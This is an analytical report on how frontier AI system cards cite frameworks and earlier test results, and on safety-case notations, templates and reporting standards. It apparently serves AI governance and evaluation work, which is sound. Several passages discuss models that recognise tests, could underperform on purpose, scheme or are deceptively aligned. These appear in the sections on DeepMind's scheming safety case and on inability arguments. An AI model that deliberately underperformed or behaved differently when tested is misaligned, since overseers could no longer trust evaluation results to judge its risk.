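A claim can assert one thing about one system and still be impossible to check from the document that contains it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, states that the model does not reach the critical capability level for cybersecurity. To check that claim, a reader needs the definition of the level, which is in the company's safety framework. Incorporation by reference means making a claim, definition or piece of evidence part of a document by pointing to another document. Similarly, tenants who sign a lease that applies "the building rules" also accept those rules, whether or not they have read them.

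Developers cite other documents for thresholds, test results, risk assessments and evidence. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) states that the company assessed dangerous capabilities in accordance with its safety framework, which it cites only by company and year. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases its conclusion about severe risks on tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash. Readers of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) who want more detail on its evaluations and safeguards have to consult the company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a risk assessment of an earlier model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the public summary of a longer framework, which the company maintains under European rules and has not published in full.

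### Targets that change

The xAI citation went out of date in less than three months. xAI published four dated versions of its framework in 2025, so the company and year don't identify one. The timing suggests the version of 30 December, which allowed deployment only if a model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. On 30 June 2026 xAI replaced that threshold with a general statement about acceptable risk, without publishing an account of the changes. Readers who now look up the framework by name will probably find a standard that xAI had not yet written when it tested Grok 4.20.

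These details come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how often developers revise their frameworks without saying what they changed. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and each developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which gave 710 commitments to classify. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose or what follows from a result.

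For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. Zhu counts one of Microsoft's changes as partly announced. Microsoft used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months, and now commits to doing so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader would know where to look but not that the discussions may become less frequent.

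Four of the twelve pairs were xAI's, and xAI gave no account of any of them. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and left 118 unmentioned. The strict rate of silent revision includes the partly announced changes and the lenient rate leaves them out:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

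Across all twelve pairs, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict count, developers failed to announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers seem to describe these changes more vaguely than they describe strengthened commitments, but not to leave them out much more often.

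The strict rate is more robust than the lenient one. Zhu used Claude, a model made by one of the twelve developers, for the first round of classification, and later re-examined the disputed cases. This lowered the strict rate from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. No human classified the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules. Other Claude models classified a sample, but their agreement with Zhu about what developers had announced was below the level researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The strict rate falls to 49% if all changes in one section of a framework count as one.

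Two texts with the same version number can contain different commitments. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of version 1.1 of its framework to exclude models that match, but don't exceed, the most capable ones.

The best protection is a redline, a copy that marks every edit. Anthropic publishes redlines for most revisions of its framework. For the revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries did not identify two of them. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and on the strict count it did not announce 58 of the 86 material changes. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change with its direction. Current legal duties on revision do not require this.

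Web pages can also change after they are published. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3 of its framework in a post dated September 2025. That post now includes a section on version 3.1, dated April 2026, so a reader can tell the two apart. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its cards, is less helpful because it lists only one "published or updated" date for each card and has no column for what an update changed.

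### Vague targets

A cited document whose text is fixed must also be specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

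The most relevant finding for someone reading a card is that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk that they are willing to accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. If a card states that the remaining risk is acceptable under the developer's framework, but the framework never defines "acceptable", citing it makes the claim look more precise than it is. Phrases such as "may consider" also weaken claims about what a developer will do, since almost any conduct is consistent with them.

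Google's threshold for models that speed up AI research shows how this vagueness can carry over into a card. As Zhu quotes it, version 2 of the framework covered models that had substantially accelerated AI progress or could do so, and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3 omits the example and the word "can", so a model reaches the level only if someone *has used* it to accelerate progress substantially beyond historical rates. Read literally, that condition could hardly be met before release. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind reports that the model did not reach the level and gives its average score on a set of AI research tasks as 1.27, but doesn't give the score that would have triggered an alert.

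Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, not conduct, so a developer with a low score may do much more than it promises. The researchers also used judgement to score 780 combinations of developer and criterion. Several developers have since revised their frameworks, so a card from late 2026 may cite a version that the researchers never scored.

### Results from an earlier model

Testing every model fully would be slow and expensive, and developers release models quickly. Gemini 3.8 Flash came three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash (The Next Web, 2026). Developers therefore carry results over from one model to the next.

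Google uses what it calls a safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a critical capability level as one at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each critical capability level has a lower alert threshold. In the cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google assumed that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level.

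That assumption depends on how fast models improve. Let A be the alert threshold, C the critical level and G the largest improvement that Google could make between tests, all on the same scale. The assumption is safe if

G ≤ C − A.

If the alert threshold is 60 and the critical level is 80, the buffer is 20 points. A model that scores 59 passes, but an improvement of 22 points before the next test would take its successor past the critical level undetected. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google gives neither the size of the buffer nor the interval between tests, though it says it also tests when it detects a significant jump in capability.

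A further objection comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), which reviews a Google safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of its own. The case argues partly that the model lacks situational awareness, such as the ability to recognise that it is being tested. The reviewers point out that situational awareness also makes a product more useful, so Google has a commercial reason to build a capability that the case relies on the model lacking. They recommend that the case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Google's later results support their concern. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently, and Google judged Gemini 3.7 Flash stronger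 still.

Google's cards for its smaller Flash models include a good example of carry-over and a later, weaker one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published in May, relies on February tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google described as its most generally capable model. Google reported that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach a critical level because it showed no material improvement over 3.1 Pro in the areas the company's framework covers. Earlier models had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google ran extra tests in that area. The claim of no material improvement was plausible, since 3.1 Pro still beat 3.5 Flash on several benchmarks in the card.

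Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) used nearly the same wording, although the premise had become much harder to defend. In the card's table, 3.6 Flash beats 3.1 Pro on every benchmark. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, it scores 63.9% against 42.6%, and machine-learning research is one of the areas the framework covers. Automating research requires much more than skill at set engineering tasks, so this doesn't show that 3.6 Flash was near a critical level. But Google should have explained why a gain of 21 percentage points was not a material increase in performance.

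The next full test, of Gemini 3.7 Flash, supported Google's conclusion, though not its reasoning. The model outscored 3.6 Flash on most benchmarks but stayed below the alert threshold for accelerating AI research and below every critical level. It did reach the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro had been below the CBRN alert threshold.

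The buffer assumption covers only models whose predecessor stayed below the alert threshold, so in these two areas Google needs to compare Gemini 3.8 Flash directly with the older model. Google DeepMind states that its assessments found no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in the relevant areas, but the card doesn't include the results. It also doesn't mention extra cyber tests like those for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, although the unspecified assessments may include some. Readers have to open the 3.7 Flash card to learn that the older model had reached two alert thresholds.

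The marketing figures in Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* give some idea of what changed. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, rises from 81.6% for 3.7 Flash to 90.8% for 3.8 Flash. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, falls slightly from 45.7% to 45.4%. Neither benchmark tests safety, but command-line skill could plausibly help an attacker, so for cyberattacks the claim of no material increase needs more support than these figures provide.

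Sometimes a developer implicitly relies on other models' safety results without explaining why they apply to the new model. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks, so it wasn't a frontier model. Yet OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks, though below the company's threshold. GPT-4o's results couldn't show that a more capable model was also below that threshold. The reasoning models' results could show this only if those models were at least as capable as GPT-4.1 in every dangerous area, and beating it on many benchmarks doesn't establish that.

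A developer that carries a result over should account for changes in capability, tools and safeguards.

| What may have changed | What the developer should show | What would end the carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Both models took the same tests in each dangerous area, with equal effort to draw out their abilities | The new model does materially better in any of those areas |
| Tools | The new model has no search, code, memory or agent tools that the testers of the old model lacked | A product team connects the model to a new tool |
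| Safeguards | The same filters and monitoring run on the new model, and attacks on it succeed no more often | A filter changes, or the new model refuses less reliably |

Safeguards need separate evidence because they can get worse even when capability doesn't change. On an automated test of content safety across languages, 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash, though Google's manual review found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Even if a finding that the earlier model can't do something also holds for the later one, a claim about refusals needs a new test.

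### References that nobody can follow

To find the safety policies for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reader must follow references from its card through the cards for 3.7, 3.6 and 3.5 Flash to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. If Google had changed its policies between these models, the reader would have to work out which card applied. The reference from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the report on Gemini 3 Pro has a different fault. Google wrote that report about the older model, so it can't describe the tests of the newer one unless Google has since added them.

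Other cited documents are no longer available. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework accompanies its safety framework and addresses legal requirements. Its changelog lists four versions from December 2025 to July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them. For example, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in June 2026, and a reader without a saved copy can't compare the old wording with the new.

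Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence, such as details of a test involving dangerous biological information. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access. If a developer writes "The claim about novices rests entirely on a trial in a confidential annex" rather than "Further evidence is in a confidential annex", the public at least knows which claim it is taking on trust.

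Two documents can also cite each other as support for the same claim. Suppose a card states that a model's risk is low because a risk report reached that conclusion, and the report relied on the card's description of the model as safe. If the card also contains test results, the report can rely on those, but otherwise neither document has any evidence. A reviewer can detect this circularity by following each reference until it ends in a result, a definition or an openly stated assumption.

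### Writing a checkable reference

Copying everything into every card would avoid these problems, but copies become inconsistent. A table in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro, while a footnote, apparently left over from an older card, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline for tone. Google also published two scores for 3.7 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 85.8% in the model's card and 81.6% in the developer's guide. The test set-ups may have been different, but someone who saw one score wouldn't know about the other. A single definition that every card cites is easier to correct and keeps the cards short. The best compromise is to restate the claim in the card and cite another document for the evidence.

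A checkable reference follows five rules:

1. Restate the borrowed claim or definition, so that a reader knows what it is without opening the target.
2. Cite the target's version, date and exact passage.
3. Archive a copy and publish its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.
4. Explain what the target contributes and which claim would lose its support without it.
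5. Set an expiry condition, either a date or an event after which nobody should rely on the claim without a new check.

A hash can show whether a file has changed but can't recover the old text, so the archived copy still matters. For a confidential annex, the developer can publish only the hash. A reviewer who later gets access can then check whether the annex is the one the developer cited.

Applied to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rules might produce a passage like this invented one, with the missing details in square brackets:

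> Gemini 3.8 Flash does not reach CBRN Uplift Level 1, defined as [definition] in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework (17 April 2026, [passage and hash]). Google did not repeat its full tests on this model. In August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for this level but not the level itself ([card, passage and hash]). Google ran [named tests] on both models with the same tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored [result] and 3.7 Flash scored [result]. Without this comparison, the August result would not support the claim. The claim expires on [date], or earlier if Google trains the model further, gives it new tools or changes its safeguards.

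OpenAI has adopted part of the fifth rule. When it judges a model's risk acceptable, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. It also lists events that could require an updated report on a model in the European Union, such as further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or a serious incident. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. However, it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which is questionable because people may go on using the old one.

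An expiry date is useful even if the model never changes, because people find better ways to use the model. This is partly why OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. But its framework breaks the second rule when it refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework without giving a version. Appendix B could contain different rules in a new edition.

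Engineers who write conventional safety cases have more formal tools for such references. In Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram, they can divide a large case into modules, each with an interface that lists the claims other modules may rely on, the assumptions behind those claims and anything the module itself relies on from elsewhere. An away goal is a claim that appears in one module but has its supporting argument in another. For example, a car's braking module might include the away goal that the tyres grip wet asphalt well enough, which the tyre module supports for cars of up to two tonnes. If a heavier battery later takes the car over two tonnes, anyone who compares the new weight with the interface can see that the tyre module no longer supports the braking argument.

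The reference in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card is a little like an away goal, because Google restates the result for 3.7 Flash and names the card that supports it. But the 3.7 Flash card has no interface, so a reader can't tell how much a later model could improve, or which tools it could gain, before the August result stopped applying to it. Google could state these limits in a few lines when it publishes a card, since its staff will have to work them out before they reuse the result.

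## Choosing a template for a safety case

Engineers usually write a safety argument in one of two notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), which the consultancy Adelard developed. A notation fixes only the kinds of element in an argument and how they connect, while a template also supplies most of the argument and leaves the writer to fill in the details of a particular system. A developer can choose one of each, or write plain prose.

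### One argument in two notations

A case in CAE consists of claims, evidence and the argument steps between them, which CAE simply calls arguments. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example of a claim. A baker who wants to show a school that a birthday cake is safe might write this in CAE:

- Claim 1: Friday's cake is safe for a child with a nut allergy.
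  - Argument: The cake is safe if no nuts got in through the ingredients or the equipment.
  - Side-claim: Nuts had no other way in. Evidence: an inspection of the kitchen.
  - Claim 1.1: The ingredients contained no nuts. Evidence: the packet labels.
  - Claim 1.2: The mixer and tin carried no traces of nuts. Evidence: a swab test from that morning.

The GSN version has more kinds of element:

- Goal 1: Friday's cake is safe for a child with a nut allergy.
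  - Context: "Nuts" means peanuts and tree nuts.
  - Strategy: Argue over each way that nuts could get into the cake.
  - Assumption: Ingredients and equipment are the only ways in.
  - Justification: The school's allergy guidance tells bakers to check both.
  - Goal 1.1: The ingredients contained no nuts. Solution: the packet labels.
  - Goal 1.2: The mixer and tin carried no traces of nuts. Solution: the swab test report.

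Both would be drawn as boxes and arrows. In slides on spacecraft electronics, Witulski (2016) matches a GSN goal to a claim, a strategy to an inference, and a solution to evidence.

The two versions differ mainly in how the baker treats the other ways in. The CAE version covers them with a side-claim, which looks unfinished until someone supplies evidence. The GSN version covers them with an assumption, which Adelard describes as a proposition with no support in the argument. A GSN diagram can therefore look complete even when its weakest premise has no support, so reviewers should read the assumptions early.

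GSN also has a way to record objections. The German research institute fortiss has a machine-readable version of GSN, which defines a defeater as a goal or solution that challenges any other element. If the baker made almond biscuits after the swab test, a reviewer could attach that fact to the swab report as a defeater.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020 as a stricter way to build CAE arguments. Writers use a small set of standard steps, such as decomposition, which divides a claim into parts, and substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. Each step has a side-claim that states when it is valid.

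Bloomfield and Rushby also require the writer to justify each interpretation of a measurement. If the baker concludes from a negative swab that the mixer was clean, she must give a further reason, such as that she swabbed the parts where residue collects.

To weigh a piece of evidence, an assessor asks how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure is the logarithm of this ratio, where E is the evidence and C the claim:

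P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose a swab for nut traces comes back negative 99% of the time when a mixer is clean and 10% of the time when it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 9.9, so a negative swab is good evidence that the mixer is clean. The recipe would list no nuts whether or not the mixer was clean, so its ratio is 1 and it is no evidence that the mixer is clean. Likewise, good behaviour in a safety test is no evidence that a model is safe if the model recognises tests and would behave well in them whether or not it was safe.

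The writer also records each defeater and how it was resolved. The aim is an indefeasible argument, meaning that no credible remaining doubt would change the decision. This method makes a case longer, and for frontier AI the probabilities would mostly be guesses. But even with a rough ratio, the writer can spot evidence that would look the same if the claim were false.

### What the standards require

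ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the general international standard for assurance cases, which include safety cases. It requires a top-level claim, an argument linking that claim to the evidence through any subclaims, and explicit assumptions. It doesn't prescribe a notation, so a developer could comply with a numbered list in a text file. A bad argument could also comply, because the standard sets requirements for the presence and structure of these elements but not for their quality.

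UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, covers the content of a safety case in more detail. It also requires claims, arguments and evidence in a notation of the developer's choice. It adds long lists of topics and common mistakes for the developer to address, and it requires an independent assessment. Neither standard was written for frontier models, but UL 4600's lists would be a useful pattern for a frontier AI standard.

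A developer who chooses GSN can follow the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network. The standard defines the notation. A developer can use its rules to check that a diagram is well formed, but judging whether the swab test was any good requires knowledge of swab testing.

### The cyber inability template

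*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE to set out a five-stage inability argument for cyberattacks, based on a hypothetical system. The paper came from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

1. Top claim. Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Unlike the earlier sketch with its one-in-ten-million threshold, this claim has no number, because the authors think evaluation results can't yet support one.
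2. Risk models. The developer lists ways the system could cause serious harm, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the system helps a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks, to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. It "uplifts" the analyst if it makes her as effective as an attacker in a higher tier, starting with a cybersecurity apprentice who has one to three years' experience.
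3. Proxy tasks. In the main example, these are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them.
4. Evaluation settings. The developer decides how to run the tasks. The model can work as an automated agent, work as an agent with human hints, or help human volunteers.
5. Results. The scores stay below the apprentice's level, and the developer shows that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

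The template covers unknown kinds of attack separately because nobody can write tests for them in advance. For these attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

The table gives the main ways each link can fail, most of which Goemans and colleagues identify themselves.

| Link | What must be true | How it can fail |
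|---|---|---|
| Top claim to unknown attacks | The developer detects a new kind of attack and stops it in time | Harm spreads too fast, copies of an open model are beyond recall, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product |
| Top claim to risk models | The list includes the easiest routes to serious harm | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Risk models to proxy tasks | A model that fails the tasks can't help a real attacker | The developer picks tasks the model does badly on, or skills combine in ways that separate scores miss |
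| Proxy tasks to thresholds | The scores of human volunteers show where real help begins | Volunteers lack the motivation of real attackers |
| Proxy tasks to settings | The settings cover the ways attackers would use the model | An attacker builds a better agent than the testers did |
| Settings to results | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Attackers have better training data, or the model deliberately underperforms |

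The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, because a system that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This reasoning is sensible for skill but doesn't cover scale. A system that lets an apprentice run a hundred attacks at once may cause a hundred times the damage without moving him up a tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest further work on the volume of attacks and on systems that attack on their own.

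Three side-claims in the template have no evidence. The claim that known and unknown kinds of attack together cover every attack needs none, because it is true by definition. The other two are assumptions that the developer has considered every relevant feature of the proxy tasks, and that it has found every important reason why a test might understate the model's ability. Someone who fills in the template for a real model should support both assumptions with evidence, or at least tell the decision-maker that they are unsupported.

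### When a model approaches the threshold

Inability arguments get weaker as scores rise, even while the model stays below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is an apprentice's success rate of 35% on a set of tasks. If a model solves 2 out of 40, or 5%, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on tasks of this kind runs from about 1% to 17%, well below the apprentice's rate. If it solves 11 out of 40, or 27.5%, the interval runs from about 16% to 43%. The model's score is still below the threshold, but its true success rate could be higher than the apprentice's.

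More tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove the other doubts. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes the template as good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence should fall as results approach a threshold. Near the threshold, small errors in the choice of tasks, the threshold or the testing can reverse the conclusion.

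Gemini 3.7 Flash reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks in August 2026, though Google judged it to be below the critical level. An inability argument for such a model has to show that it really does fall short of the critical level and that better tools won't close the gap. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be able to underperform on purpose. That is harder to assume now that Gemini 3.1 Pro passes situational awareness challenges almost every time and Mythos 5.2 produces outputs suggesting that it is being tested. Neither finding shows that a model has underperformed on purpose, but recognising a test is one of the skills it would need to do so.

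If a model scores high on capture-the-flag tasks, the developer can no longer use those tasks to show that the model is unable to carry out a serious attack. High scores don't prove that the model is dangerous, because a real power station has defenders and a practice system usually doesn't. The developer can run harder tasks, but it should decide beforehand what score would make the claim of inability fail. Otherwise, it could keep replacing each test that the model passes.

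Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer needs a different argument. The developer can argue that safeguards prevent the model from causing the harm (a control argument) or that the model wouldn't cause the harm even if it could (a trustworthiness argument). Either argument may still depend on showing inability for narrower claims. For example, a developer that relies on filters against misuse also has to show that the model can't do serious damage on its own initiative.

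### A framework for other kinds of argument

Goemans and colleagues' template covers one argument about one risk. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published a more general set of parts for safety cases, which they drew from their review of 112 studies.

Safety claims can be divided into three types. An assertion-based claim states that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another system. A constrained claim covers only certain conditions, such as text-only use by a company's own staff. A capability-limited claim attributes safety to something the system can't do, either because of outside controls or because of the model itself.

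Their arguments fall into six types. The last column below adds a question for the reviewer.

| Argument type | Reason for believing the claim | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several layers of protection each do their job | Could one event defeat several layers at once? |
| Comparative | The system does no worse than an accepted one | How safe was the accepted one? |
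| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit, or the developer followed a risk framework | Who set the limit, and how uncertain is the estimate? |
| Causal | The developer found the cause of a failure and removed it | Could the same failure have another cause? |
| Capability-oriented | The system can't cause the harm, or controls prevent it | Would this still hold with better tools? |
| Normative | The system complies with a recognised standard | Do systems that comply turn out to be safe? |

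Evidence comes in seven types: tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, records from real use, and studies of a model's internal workings. The categories overlap on purpose. For instance, an argument from following a framework counts as both risk-based and normative. Lee and colleagues' sample wording for this argument includes the premise that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". The template is useful because writers who use it have to state this premise, which many system cards depend on without stating.

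Lee and colleagues combine these parts into four patterns, for discovering new risks through testing, comparing systems when no correct answer exists, managing updates and applying several risk thresholds. The comparison pattern works like this:

1. Claim that system X is at least as safe as comparator Z for a given task, on stated measures.
2. Show that both systems face the same task, data and conditions.
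3. Show that X is at least as consistent as Z, for example when someone rewords a question.
4. Show that X's abilities stay within accepted limits on controlled tasks.
5. Show that X causes harm no more often than Z, and recovers at least as well, in exercises where people or AI agents probe it for faults.
6. Combine the measures into one index and show that X is not worse than Z by more than a margin fixed in advance.
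7. Explain why Z is a reasonable system to compare with.

Step 6 is what statisticians call a non-inferiority test. If R is the risk and δ the largest acceptable increase, the developer must show with a stated level of confidence that

Δ = R(X) − R(Z) ≤ δ.

The evidence for all seven steps would include test protocols, data, logs, analysis scripts, expert reports and independent audits.

Lee and colleagues tried the pattern on a pilot system for assessing bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid, and in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of people were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases, and pairs of a person and GPT-4o in 2.8%. The difference is less than half a bid, so it isn't evidence that the pairs with GPT-4o were better.

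The pilot also shows how someone can fill in a template incorrectly. Lee and colleagues set the margin δ at 5%, but in the threshold step they compare it with the mixed pairs' total rate of 2.8% instead of the difference between the two rates. If we treat the two rates as coming from separate samples of 200, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 percentage points. The mixed pairs would therefore pass the correct test too, but only because a five-point margin is so generous that it allows inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%.

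Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is correct, since two reviewers can agree on the wrong supplier. Although GPT-4o was once a frontier model, the pilot examined its reliability at a clerical task. Lee and colleagues have not tested the framework on the severe risks of a real frontier model, so developers should treat it as a checklist of possible arguments, not a proven method.

### The objection from safety engineers

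Feakins and colleagues think that writers of frontier AI safety cases have borrowed the name and the diagrams from safety engineering but left out much of the method. These writers justify using safety cases by pointing to aviation, nuclear power and other industries, but that justification applies only if they also adopt those industries' techniques.

The missing method begins long before release, when engineers identify hazards (potential sources of harm) and try to eliminate them. If they can't, they reduce the likelihood or severity of the harm, keep a log of what they did and have a named person decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In the UK, they must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The safety case explains and justifies this work, so it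 can't replace the work itself.

Feakins and colleagues' complaint that the cyber template is missing an argument also has some merit. To get from the monitoring and emergency plans to the claim about novel attacks, the template needs a premise something like "the developer will detect a novel attack before it does serious harm, and will then stop the system in time." Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters that challenge this premise right after they describe the evidence: harm may outpace monitoring, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. If the template stated the premise, a reader would see at once that these are objections to the central step of the argument.

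Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative case in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events sit beneath that goal. One is CBRN capabilities, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

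They also work through the CBRN hazard in a short example. The training data contains some dangerous information, and there is too much data to remove all of it, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including any extra tendency to flatter users that the human feedback caused. Testing the model at release could show that it refuses harmful requests, but not which alternatives the developer had considered or who had accepted the side effects.

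The sketch has its own weaknesses. Its evidence comes from published research rather than from one system, so it illustrates the form of a case without showing that any model is safe. Its top goal is absolute, although its authors accept that some risk always remains. Their appeal to established practice is also weaker because Buhl and colleagues found little evidence that the practice works.

AISI defended early sketches in 2024, before this critique. It argued that a detailed sketch, even one with guessed details, is easier to check for flaws than a high-level argument, and that sketching shows which research is needed before more dangerous models arrive. AISI also saw researchers' wide disagreement about the risks as a reason to publish arguments so that others could challenge them. It accepts that a full safety case would also cover safety culture and staff training.

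Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses. A sketch can improve research even without a hazard analysis, and the faults that Feakins and colleagues found in the cyber template are partly a sign that publishing it worked. But a developer that wants to release a model needs records of what it did during development, and should start collecting them before training because it can't reconstruct them all later.

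### Prose, a table or a diagram

The choice of format depends mostly on what a reviewer will find hardest to check. The comparison below is based on judgement, not experiments.

| Format | What it makes easier to check | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Whether each reason is plausible, and how far the writer qualifies it | Smooth writing can hide a missing step, and reviewers must find the claims themselves |
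| Table of claims | Whether every claim has conditions, evidence and a finding that would refute it | Readers can't easily see how the claims combine |
| Graphical argument | Which claims depend on which evidence, and what fails if one test is invalid | Readers need training, someone must keep the diagram up to date, and neat boxes can make a weak argument look rigorous |

For most system cards, the best starting point is probably a table of the claims on which the release depends, with a paragraph of prose for each difficult inference. Missing evidence is easy to spot in a table because it leaves an empty cell. A table is also quick to update for the next model, which matters if a developer releases models every few weeks.

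A diagram is worth making when one piece of evidence supports many claims. In a completed version of the cyber template, the same testers might run the evaluations for every risk model. If they hadn't drawn out the AI's full ability, all those results would be in doubt, and a diagram would show this better than a table that repeats the same caveat in a dozen rows. The diagram still needs prose beside it, since readers can't tell from a box labelled "expert input" why the experts were right.

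CAE is the better notation for readers new to safety cases. Goemans and colleagues chose it for its simplicity, though they still had to define more than 30 terms to keep the text in the boxes short. GSN suits developers whose reviewers already know it, or whose cases are large enough to need separate modules. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, so developers can hire engineers who already know how to read it.

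A developer that is unsure whether to use a diagram can write the argument in prose first and give it to a colleague who hasn't seen it. If the colleague can't tell which claims would fail if a particular test were invalid, the argument needs a diagram.

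## Reporting standards and legal requirements for system cards

A template gives a safety argument its structure, but most arguments about frontier models still depend on test results. A score of 60% means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the test was, how the developer ran it or how well a human expert would do. A reporting standard lists the details a developer should publish with each result so that outsiders can interpret it and compare models. Even when a test is well reported, the developer's conclusion about safety may not follow from the result.

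Laws on system cards determine what a developer must publish, whether it must explain why the risk is acceptable, and whether anyone outside the company must check its claims.

### The STREAM checklist

STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist for reporting on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that measure chemical and biological risk. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published it in 2025 after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories.

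| Category | Criteria | What a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and capability that the test concerns, the results that would rule the capability in or out, and an example question with a response |
| 2. Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, their format, how the developer set the grading criteria, and who or what graded the answers |
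| 3. Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for drawing out the model's full ability |
| 4. Model performance | 3 | Statistics such as the mean, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other test conditions |
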